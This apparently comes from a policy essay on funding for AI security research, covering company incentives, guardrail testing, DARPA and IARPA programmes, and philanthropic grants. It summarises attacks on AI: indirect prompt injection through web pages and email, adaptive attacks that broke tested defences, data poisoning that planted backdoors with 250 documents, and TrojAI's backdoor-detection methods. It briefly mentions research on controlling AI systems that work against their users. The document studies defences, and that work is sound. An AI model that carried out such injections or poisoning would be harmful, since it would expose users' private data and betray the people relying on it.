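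This is a good argument about what is best for the company, but the answer changes when harm to outsiders is included. Suppose that 1% of inputs are attacks, and that each successful attack does the company as much damage as an ordinary error and does outsiders nine times that much. The company will give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for a robust model. If it counted everyone's losses, it would give up as many as 8.7. A robust model that is 5 points less accurate would therefore be worth using overall, but a company that counts only its own losses would sensibly reject it.

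Like Gordon and Loeb, Raff and colleagues take the quality of today's defences as given. If a new training method reduced the loss of accuracy from 5 points to half a point, many more companies would want it. So Raff and colleagues can be right that most companies shouldn't build robust models for now, even if the world spends too little on finding better ones.

The share of inputs that are attacks may have risen since 2023. Raff and colleagues wrote mostly about classifiers, many of which never receive input from strangers, whereas an AI agent that reads email receives it constantly. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security response centre now ranks indirect prompt injection among the most common techniques in real incidents. However, that ranking covers only incidents that reach Microsoft, and a common technique may do little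 damage.

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition that collected over 600,000 attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that companies don't need to worry about such attacks in 99% of their deployments. Someone who tricks a company's customer-service chatbot into writing hate speech could have got the same text elsewhere. A system that retrieves customers' records mainly needs correct access permissions, and an agent that runs code needs to be cut off from other systems and outside data. The exception is an assistant that reads untrusted messages and can also send messages, because it could forward a user's private email to an attacker.

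Schulhoff's 99% is a guess, and the exception is important because it covers assistants with access to email, which many companies now want to sell. He attributes the lack of serious damage partly to companies not yet having deployed agents widely, and he expects people to get hurt as they do.

### Counting papers and people

Published research can't show how much work companies do. The 11,000 preprints that NIST's taxonomy mentions show that attacks on machine learning are not an obscure subject, but that total doesn't separate company papers from those by universities or nonprofits. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has mapped the safety research that AI companies publish. Such a map can show which subjects companies are willing to discuss in public.

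Much of the work never becomes a paper. Microsoft spent months trying to block EchoLeak, and its engineers must have learned something about prompt injection, but a count of papers would miss that. It would also miss the test results that developers publish in documents accompanying new models. Anyone counting papers by institution must also decide how to credit joint work, such as the paper on breaking defences that Schulhoff wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and authorship does not show who paid for the research.

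Paper counts can also make the field look healthier than it is. A new attack on a model that everyone knows is breakable may be easy to publish but nearly useless. Schulhoff says that people outside the big developers should mostly stop researching attacks. He would like more research on defences but sees no promising direction for it. If he is right, doubling the number of papers might achieve very little.

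Still, publication counts are useful for the economic argument, because a company might spend the right amount on protecting its own product but keep its research secret, contributing almost nothing that other developers can use. Good counts would help reveal this if someone also checked whether the papers contained anything worth copying.

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, listed organisations working on security problems connected with very powerful AI and estimated how many people at each had contributed. She concluded that AI red-teaming was relatively well resourced, with enough funding, talent and attention that she doesn't recommend it as a top priority. She calls her investigation "relatively shallow" and stresses that it is not Coefficient Giving's official position.

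Her list of neglected problems includes protecting models from theft and sabotage, controlling who can use a model for dangerous purposes, verifying what computing power is being used for, using AI workers that nobody fully trusts, and detecting AI systems that run without permission. She estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced work on these problems, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. By comparison, her estimates are 120 to 150 people for securing code written by AI and 150 to 200 for securing critical infrastructure such as power and water.

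On its face, this is evidence against a shortage of AI-specific security research. Red-teaming belongs to that field, whereas much of Chaver's list is ordinary security applied to valuable computers. But the two overlap, since protecting a model from sabotage includes keeping poisoned data out of its training. Chaver counts 30 to 50 people working on this and other kinds of sabotage during development. Red-teamers also mostly find flaws, so the field could have enough of them to show that every model can be broken and still have too few people who can build a model that resists attack.

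Chaver's estimates also have limits, which she acknowledges. She probably missed private research, and she left out work that depends heavily on machine-learning research, the most likely source of a better design for language models. She also compared problems by how much they matter for a global catastrophe. By that measure, a leak of a law firm's files would matter very little, however much the firm would pay to prevent it.

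### Do the products work, and can buyers tell?

Companies also buy protection for their AI systems, and a healthy market for it would weaken the case that they underinvest. According to Schulhoff, most vendors sell automated red-teaming tools and guardrails. The red-teaming tools generate attacks and try them on a customer's model. Guardrails are usually smaller language models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks harmful.

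He describes how a sale might go, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. A vendor runs its red-teaming tool on a large company's chatbot and finds many ways to make it misbehave. The alarmed head of security asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail that supposedly stops almost every attack. But all current language models can be broken, so the tool would have found attacks against any of them, and the customer learns nothing new from the demonstration.

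A guardrail's high score is often misleading too. Vendors usually test a guardrail on a fixed set of attacks that people wrote to fool other models, but a real attacker would see what it blocks and try something else. When Schulhoff and his co-authors used attacks that adapted in this way, they broke every defence they tested. Schulhoff sells courses and red-teaming, so his advice to train or hire experts would bring him business. But he also tells most companies that they have no problem, which is unlikely to win him customers.

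Other tests give more mixed results. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid secrets in models' instructions and tried to extract them with an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter with fixed rules, written in ordinary code outside the model, held. It checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

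This doesn't contradict Schulhoff, who mostly criticises guardrails that are themselves language models and allows that very specific ones may be useful. A fixed rule works best when the defender knows what to look for. It is much harder to write a rule that recognises every summary an attacker has falsified, or every email an assistant shouldn't have sent. The test was not fully independent, because most of the authors work at Swept AI, whose product the paper recommends for checking such defences.

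Independent tests of AI security products were slow to appear. In May 2025, *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* reported that no studies of commercial security products for language models existed, although researchers had tested many attacks. A month later, *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, an evaluation of tools that detect prompt injection, concluded that the field still needed reliable ones. The British government may not know which products are on sale. In a survey that closed in January 2026, DSIT asked British security companies which AI security tools they offered so that it could map the market, according to *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security*.

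Even honestly reported test results can confuse buyers. In November 2025, Anthropic published figures for prompt injection attacks against a version of its model Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) records that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A buyer who compares one company's result for a single attempt with another's for a hundred could easily choose the less secure product.

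A buyer also can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was 63%, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. A buyer would need to know which tasks resemble its own and how many attempts a real attacker would make, and few buyers know either.

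Many businesses don't try to judge the security of what they buy. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 39% of businesses said they didn't expect AI companies to build any particular security features into their products, and another 33% weren't sure. Only 2% mentioned protection against hacking. When DSIT asked about buying software in general in its late 2025 survey, 22% of businesses said security was a major consideration, while 38% said it wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. Anderson had noticed the same preference for big names among managers.

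By contrast, 69% of large businesses in the same survey considered security to a large extent when buying software, and the share among medium-sized businesses rose from 43% to 54% in a year. This fits the view that business customers will push developers towards better security. But customers can push only for what they can measure, and a company with a large budget can still be misled by a test. It may even overspend on weak guardrails while the research that could replace them goes unfunded.

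### What would prove underinvestment

To prove underinvestment, someone would have to identify research that companies could have paid for but didn't, and show that its total benefits would have exceeded its cost. They would need to know what companies already spend, including on secret work. They would also have to estimate how much the extra research would reduce losses, and how those losses are divided between the company and everyone else.

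The surveys, headcounts and product tests don't measure what companies spend on AI security research, how much it benefits them, or the losses that security flaws cause. Companies can report a single security budget that combines research on prompt injection with spending on passwords and building guards. Even the researchers can't be sure of the benefit, because a project might fail. Losses are the hardest to measure, since the people who suffer them may never learn the cause.

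DSIT's breaches survey asked businesses what their most disruptive security breach of the past year had cost them. The median answer was £0, and even the highest 5% of answers started at only £4,000. Perhaps most breaches do little harm, but a business can also report a cost of £0 when attackers stole its customers' details and used them to defraud those customers elsewhere. The survey can therefore miss losses that are relevant to whether companies underinvest. It also covers breaches of all kinds, not only attacks on AI, and DSIT warns that it may not fully capture rare, very expensive ones.

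AI security has some features that would lead an economist to suspect underinvestment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how companies that run the tools agents use would have to pay for detailed permission checks, while much of the benefit would go to other companies further up the chain. A similar split between who pays and who benefits slowed the adoption of website certificates and email authentication. The paper does not include a full economic analysis, and without one it is hard to say whether the missing checks would be worth their cost.

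The most convincing evidence would probably come from a change in who pays for the losses. Anderson's comparison of cash-machine fraud in Britain and America was persuasive because banks in the two countries faced similar criminals under different rules. Suppose one country made developers pay for leaks from hijacked assistants and another did not. If developers then spent more on defences for the first country, and total losses there fell by more than the extra spending, they had been spending too little before. If they spent more and losses hardly fell, a lack of good defences would better explain the losses, and making companies pay would not be enough to fix the problem.

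## What have governments paid for?

Governments can fund research that companies have little reason to do, because they don't need to sell the results. The best-documented programmes are American. Military and intelligence agencies have hired contractors to solve particular problems, the National Science Foundation has given grants to universities, and government institutes have run their own experiments. This research has produced good tests and a clearer idea of which defences fail, but no defence that fully stops any of the main classes of attack.

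### Defences against deception

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky early research for the US military, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in February 2019. GARD mainly addressed evasion attacks. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, gives the example of a sticker that makes a vision system mistake a tank for a school bus.

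DARPA (2019) said that existing defences mostly protected models against specific attacks that their designers already knew about. Its GARD programme sought defences that would work against broad categories of attack. According to the programme's web page, *GARD*, the agency also wanted more realistic tests and a theory of why machine-learning systems are vulnerable. The chip maker Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and described their share as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

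GARD's researchers, who included people at IBM and Google, released several tools that anyone can use. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for attacking and defending models, and covers evasion, poisoning and extraction. It existed before GARD, but DARPA (2021) wanted to make it the standard library for such work. The Armory platform lets researchers test a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and see whether the result still holds. The researchers also released a set of images for studying stickers like Turek's, and a collection of practice defences that each represent a common approach.

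The tools are a clear public good, but GARD's defences are harder to judge. Turek called them state of the art and said the Pentagon's AI office had received some, but he was describing his own agency's work. The weaknesses that Vassilev and colleagues described a year later suggest that GARD did more to improve testing than to make AI systems robust.

### Looking for hidden backdoors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), DARPA's counterpart for the US intelligence agencies, paid for TrojAI, a programme on backdoors. Many organisations use models that somebody else trained, and can't inspect the training data. IARPA therefore asked for tools that could detect a backdoor by examining the finished model. It published its request in May 2019, started work in 2020 and extended the programme in 2022 to include removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)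 Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes what four teams of contractors and several groups of testers learned.

IARPA's testing was unusually strict. NIST trained collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and kept the test models secret. The contractors submitted sealed programs that NIST ran, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Outsiders could enter too, though fewer did than IARPA had hoped. The rounds began in June 2020 with models that classify images. They later covered text, malware detection and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), and added large language models in April 2024.

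The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models because the signs of a backdoor are hard to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion uses a model's behaviour to reconstruct the input that would activate a backdoor. It takes much more computing, but was arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

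In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from all four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. But the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied greatly, and the worst was close to guessing. This matters because an attacker who can try many times may not need a reliable backdoor. However, 12 models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, detectors did almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones.

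When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a good ROC-AUC score can flag mostly clean models. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. For every thousand models, it would flag about 51, of which about 50 would be clean. Someone would then have to investigate all 51 or throw away about 50 good models.

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because some clean models have something like a backdoor. A model trained on images where cows are mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". Searching for sabotage can therefore turn up ordinary flaws, which helps developers fix them but makes it harder to prove that an attack took place.

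The testers also tried reading a language model's internal activity to see when a backdoor was active. When they used the best layer for each backdoor, this method had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. It did almost perfectly when the planted response came straight after the trigger (0.998), and less well when the response could come anywhere later (0.865). However, they trained the method on examples containing the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't have.

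Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. The teams could make backdoors less effective while keeping most of a model's accuracy, but they couldn't guarantee that they had removed a backdoor completely. Detectors also tended to overfit to one round, and adapting a technique from images to text took substantial work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team. That result is a good reason for a funder to pay for competing approaches, which a single company might regard as wasteful.

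The report's most important conclusion is that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs and newer triggers are too subtle. Reese and colleagues call these models a "security crisis". TrojAI didn't evaluate models with more than about seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, so its perfect scores don't show that anyone can certify today's leading models as free of backdoors.

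A company would have had little reason to spend years establishing this and then publish it. Reese and colleagues also say that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard benchmark and that its contractors published many papers. They are assessing their own programme, but other researchers can check the datasets.

### Testing the military's own machines

DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), pays people to attack military AI. Researchers had shown attacks on AI in simulations and controlled tests, but nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings, according to DARPA's *SABER*. The agency therefore didn't know how dangerous these attacks would be on a battlefield. In March 2025 it asked for bids to help build a red team and tools for testing autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one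 to three years.

BidPulsar, a site that copies government contract notices, lists an award of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. These three DARPA awards total $12.6 million, though the agency may have made others.

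In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told potential bidders that each exercise will last at least a week. The red team will work with different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none, so that the military can learn how much an enemy would need to know. DARPA said it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities but "not interested in defense", although the red team will share its findings with the people operating the machines.

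Participants in SABER's exercises need a SECRET clearance or higher, and DARPA must approve any publication. These restrictions are reasonable, because a paper on how to blind a particular army vehicle would help people trying to do it, but they also mean that other developers may learn little from the programme. SABER excludes generative models, so it is unlikely to produce much research on prompt injection in commercial assistants.

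SABER also has less to do with underprovision than GARD does, because the military itself suffers if an enemy fools its vehicles.

### Grants to universities

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) mostly selects projects to fund from researchers' proposals, rather than hiring researchers to solve a problem it has set. In 2021, it and its German counterpart held a workshop on security and machine learning. McDaniel, Holz and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document* that users of machine learning lacked incentives to invest in robust models, and thought that science first had to produce guarantees to make the investment worthwhile.

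If so, public research could lead companies to spend more of their own money. The workshop's participants had the most hope for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model has some property, such as giving the same answer when an attacker slightly changes an image. In 2021, the best techniques could handle only small models. The experts who met at CSET in 2022 also wanted public funding for AI research to emphasize security more, including open-source tools, and wanted governments to provide places to test models.

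In 2023 NSF's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped fund, awarded about $11 million, though much of the work it funded concerned safety problems that don't involve an attacker. Several recent NSF awards are closer to AI-specific security research, but they are small and often pay for training or better working practices.

The largest of these grants gives Indiana University $1.18 million to look for vulnerabilities in open AI models that scientists use, according to an article on a Russian technology site (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях*). Another project, VERITAS, has $896,000 over three years to protect scientific research from poisoned data and backdoored models. According to Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026), it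 will try out standard records of where models and datasets came from, and an American supercomputing centre will test a new job, the AI assurance engineer, who checks unusual AI projects before they start. The project will also teach students to recognise poisoned data. VERITAS seems a sensible use of public money because nobody sells a defence against a wrong scientific result that looks right, although most of the project applies existing knowledge.

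Hairston (2026) reports in *UB trains future AI, cybersecurity and advanced manufacturing workforce* that the University at Buffalo has two NSF grants totaling $950,000. One, for $500,000, will train 54 students to build secure AI agents for factories. The other, for $450,000, pays for undergraduates to do research on biometrics, such as identifying people from the veins in their fingers. Only the first grant is for the security of AI, so counting both would nearly double the amount. NSF also announced its first CyberAICorps scholarships in 2026, for students who will learn both to use AI for cybersecurity and to protect AI systems, but it gave no separate figure for each.

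These awards show that a grant with "AI" and "security" in its title may produce a trained graduate or a better checklist rather than a new defence. They are only a sample of what NSF funds, and its general computer-security programme has supported research on adversarial machine learning for years, so they aren't evidence that it neglects basic research.

### Government institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test leading developers' models, often before release, and do research that any developer can use. In October 2025 the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker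 would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The backdoor only made models produce gibberish, so the result may not hold for more harmful behaviour or for much bigger models.

That study is a good example of what a government laboratory can add. Anthropic could train the models and had an obvious interest in the answer, but the finding matters as much to its competitors. In March 2025 the institute also opened a £5 million grant fund, offering up to £200,000 per project for work on safety and security, including safeguards against misuse.

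Britain also announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial government money. It brings together government agencies and universities, including Oxford and Queen's University Belfast, to study AI and national security. Its work includes AI for cyber defence as well as threats to AI, so some of the initial grant may have gone to work other than research on the security of AI systems.

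The US institute, part of NIST, has tested how easily attackers can take over AI agents through prompt injection. In January 2025 its staff used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks, to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the staff's new attack 81%, so the public test alone would have made the agent look far safer than it was. In another test, repeating attacks up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

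In June 2025 the US government renamed this institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more responsibility for national security and American competitiveness. Both institutes have changed their names and emphasis within two years of starting. AI-specific security research may have gained, since both governments now stress security. But a university group planning a five-year project can't count on government priorities staying the same for that long.

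The European Union has mostly paid for networks of researchers. Its European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, which the German research centre CISPA has led since 2022, connects universities, institutes and companies. Its work includes making models robust. Singapore announced a S$50 million Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made the centre its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre also works on privacy and other ways to make digital systems trustworthy, so only part of that sum is for protecting AI from attack.

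### Where the money is moving

GARD and TrojAI have ended, and their clearest replacement is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced on 1 June 2026 in partnership with CAISI. It covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of future AI systems, and adversarial robustness, which NSF describes as AI that keeps working as intended when a thinking adversary attacks it. Research on resisting prompt injection would fit that description well.

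The agencies justify AI Forge with something close to the economic argument. Their announcement describes many of the research problems as "underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications", according to Granted AI, a site about research grants. The agencies defined the research challenges at a workshop with eight leading AI companies, according to the DARPA request for information. The companies know where their models fail, so their advice is valuable, but they might also steer public money towards work they would otherwise have paid for themselves. DARPA (2026) says it wants to complement commercial research without duplicating it. Whether it does will depend on which projects the agencies choose.

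Through AI Forge, DARPA plans to give university researchers access to frontier-scale computing and models, which may matter as much as the money. A professor with a good idea for redesigning a language model may have no way to try it at a realistic size. Companies have the models but may not want to share them with researchers who could publish embarrassing results. A government can negotiate access on behalf of many universities.

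AI Forge had 129 participating institutions in late August 2026 but no open challenges or active projects yet, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's forum. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, puts awards at $750,000 to $3 million each. If that is right, a single award could be larger than any of the recent NSF grants above. The agencies will revisit the challenges every six months. This should help them keep up with AI better than TrojAI did, but six months could be too short for research that needs several years to produce results.

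On 2 June, a day after the AI Forge announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). One clause gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". The phrase could mean finding flaws in AI, but it most likely means using AI to find flaws in other software, because the rest of that part of the order is about protecting government computers and includes a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

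The order therefore points towards AI for security, but it provides no new money. If officials redirect existing grants, some other research will lose funding, possibly including research on attacks against AI itself. The change could still be justified, since finding bugs in hospital software before criminals do is valuable.

The order also directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency's director will decide which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials with that access could also test how easily an outsider can hijack the model, but the order doesn't call for this. Because the order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure, officials might find a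 serious flaw and be unable to tell the public or a rival developer with the same problem.

### Does AI security get less than 1%?

Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA and the founding director of CSET, said at an intelligence conference on 4 September 2019 that less than 1% of AI research and development funding was going to AI security. C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* reports the remark but gives no source or calculation for the figure. It also doesn't make clear whether he meant American or worldwide funding, or whether he included private companies.

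Matheny had run an agency that pays for such research, so he was well placed to guess, and the attacks he listed were all specific to AI. But the figure is now seven years old, and nobody seems to have published a newer one with a clear method.

Security research's share of AI spending depends heavily on which figures are compared. DARPA told DefenseScoop in March 2024 that it had invested more than $2 billion in its AI Next campaign since 2018, or very roughly $330 million a year. The $10 million requested for GARD, a single programme in its last year, would be about 3% of that. The GARD request, the three SABER contracts and the recent NSF grants for Indiana, VERITAS and secure factory agents total about $25 million. That is about 0.01% of global AI investment in a single year, which a projection cited by Reese and colleagues puts at nearly $200 billion.

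Neither percentage is a serious estimate. The $25 million covers several years and leaves out TrojAI, most NSF grants, every programme outside the United States and all the work companies do themselves. The $200 billion includes more than research. To produce a useful figure, funders would have to label their grants by purpose, separating the security of AI from AI for security, and companies would have to report their research on the same basis. Even then, a share below 1% wouldn't by itself prove underinvestment.

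## What have universities and nonprofits done, and who pays them?

University researchers discovered many of the main attacks on AI, and nonprofits have run long-running experiments and compiled the lists of attacks that security staff use. Governments pay for much of the university work. Most of the other money comes from AI companies and a few rich donors, some of whom have invested in those companies. The largest donor now spends about six times as much on AI safety and security as it did in 2024. Its main concern is AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, so it's hard to tell how much of this money pays for research on attacks by people.

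### What each kind of institution has contributed

In February 2023, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, most of them at Saarland University and the German research centre CISPA, showed that text hidden in a web page could take over Microsoft's Bing Chat. They named the attack indirect prompt injection. Almost two years later, Aim Security found EchoLeak, which exploits the same weakness in another Microsoft product. Greshake and colleagues had publicly warned about a whole class of products, which the maker of any one of them had little reason to do.

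Universities have also done much of the research into which defences fail. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of MIT and Berkeley, examined nine defences against evasion from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the attacker's calculations harder, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other partly. One defence that survived came from Aleksander Madry's group at MIT, which had trained models on attacked inputs. Companies choosing a defence could use these findings without having paid for the research.

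A nonprofit research institute can keep working on a question that is no longer new, which is harder for a student who needs a thesis. In 2022, researchers at MIT, Berkeley and FAR.AI, a California nonprofit, trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. FAR.AI researchers and their colleagues then tried three ways of making Go programs more robust, and new attackers beat all three. These results are evidence that AI systems won't become secure just by becoming more capable.

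The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped fund, worked with Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind on jailbreaks. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to produce jailbreaks automatically, many of which also worked on companies' closed models. At best, the jailbreaks succeeded with about two thirds of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2.

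Other nonprofits maintain shared lists of attacks and risks. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and other companies. OWASP, a software-security nonprofit that depends on volunteers, membership fees and corporate sponsors, lists the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection came first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions. These lists rarely contain discoveries, but they let a bank and its supplier use the same name for the same problem, a service that a vendor would find hard to sell.

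Nonprofits sometimes influence companies directly. Chaver gives the example of a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which became a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. She also thinks that too few organisations outside the big developers can turn such proposals into working technology. The same problem applies to defences against prompt injection, because after a professor publishes a promising design, somebody still has to make it work in a real product.

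### Philanthropy, from $98,532 to $1 billion

One of the first philanthropic grants for AI-specific security research was only $98,532. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gave it to Benjamin Rubinstein at the University of Melbourne in 2015, according to the institute's *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Elon Musk paid for most of the grant round. Rubinstein proposed software that would look for ways to evade a model or poison its training data, so that the model's owner could find the weak points before attackers did.

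His group built a demonstration that altered a picture of one face until a recognition system mistook it for another person's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning*, he wanted to build a tool as well as write papers because existing methods required security staff to understand difficult mathematics. He thought they would never have time to redo the analysis for each new system. Four years after his grant, DARPA announced GARD, a much larger programme that paid for tools of this kind.

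Open Philanthropy then began funding university research on adversarial robustness. It gave MIT $1.43 million for Madry's research and Berkeley $330,000 for Dawn Song's. At Carnegie Mellon, it gave $330,000 to support Zico Kolter, one of Zou's co-authors, and $343,235 for Aditi Raghunathan's research. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington.

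Some of the money was for people starting their careers. Dimitris Tsipras received $330,792 at Stanford, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Longterm Wiki's *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* lists $320,000 for Robin Jia in August 2021. A year later, Chaowei Xiao received $200,000 at Arizona State University.

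These eight grants total about $4.0 million. Each was for three years, so if they had all run at once they would have provided about $1.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy made other grants for this kind of work, including an earlier one to Raghunathan, so its total for this work is higher.

Xiao's grant shows how slowly universities can spend money. He moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and by March 2024 more than 90% of the grant was still unspent, according to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*. The remaining $180,707 moved with him. This is a good way to support a researcher, but it is too slow for a developer that needs a defence soon.

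Open Philanthropy also contributed $5 million to the National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023), which had proposal deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF announced 11 university projects, including work on keeping robots safe in unfamiliar surroundings and stress-testing self-driving cars. None of the project summaries mentions a human attacker, though some of the methods may still help against attackers.

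### What the biggest donor pays for now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it says it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

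Little of this is clearly for AI-specific security research. The largest grant, $160 million, created Resolution, an organisation to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. This grant is about 40 times the size of the eight robustness grants combined. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Both organisations may produce results that help against attackers, but that is not their main purpose.

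Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety, from early 2025, is the best evidence of what it wants from security research. It offered about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas and starred eight as favourites. Four of those eight were in a group called adversarial machine learning, which included jailbreaks, backdoors and alternatives to training models on attacked inputs.

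Unlike a security team, Coefficient Giving mainly wanted to know whether an AI system might develop harmful goals by itself. In its section on jailbreaks, it was especially interested in inputs that might arise by accident in normal use, which are a different problem from instructions that a criminal plants in an email. Neither prompt injection nor model copying was among the 21 areas, though applicants could propose other topics.

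Open Philanthropy also funds security research through FAR.AI, which gives grants as well as doing research. FAR.AI's grant programme has $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking*. *Grantmaking* lists four projects, and three are clearly about attacks. In one of these three, Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich studies data poisoning, model stealing and prompt injection, along with a way of checking models for inconsistent answers. The other two develop automated red-teaming and defences against jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning. Tramèr is a sensible choice because his group helped build AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that the US institute used in its hijacking tests.

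Coefficient Giving's later call on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, focused more on institutions than on attacks. Its *Request for Proposals* gave bug bounties for AI cybersecurity and the protection of model weights as examples of what it might fund. Coefficient Giving typically preferred initial funding of $200,000 to $2 million a year. It has since moved staff away from that call so that they can look for gaps themselves. It also launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations.

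Universities also continue to receive ordinary grants. In December 2025, a team led by Pascal Poupart at Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi at Carleton won $412,500 over two years from Coefficient Giving to make AI agents safer and more reliable (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025).

### Other donors in 2026

The estimates for the 11 funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion in expected AI safety giving for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, is next with $350 million, followed by the OpenAI Foundation with $250 million and Macroscopic Ventures with $100 million. Many of these figures are guesses, and the total counts some money twice because one funder gives to another. The figures also cover all of AI safety,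 so they don't show how much goes to research on attacks.

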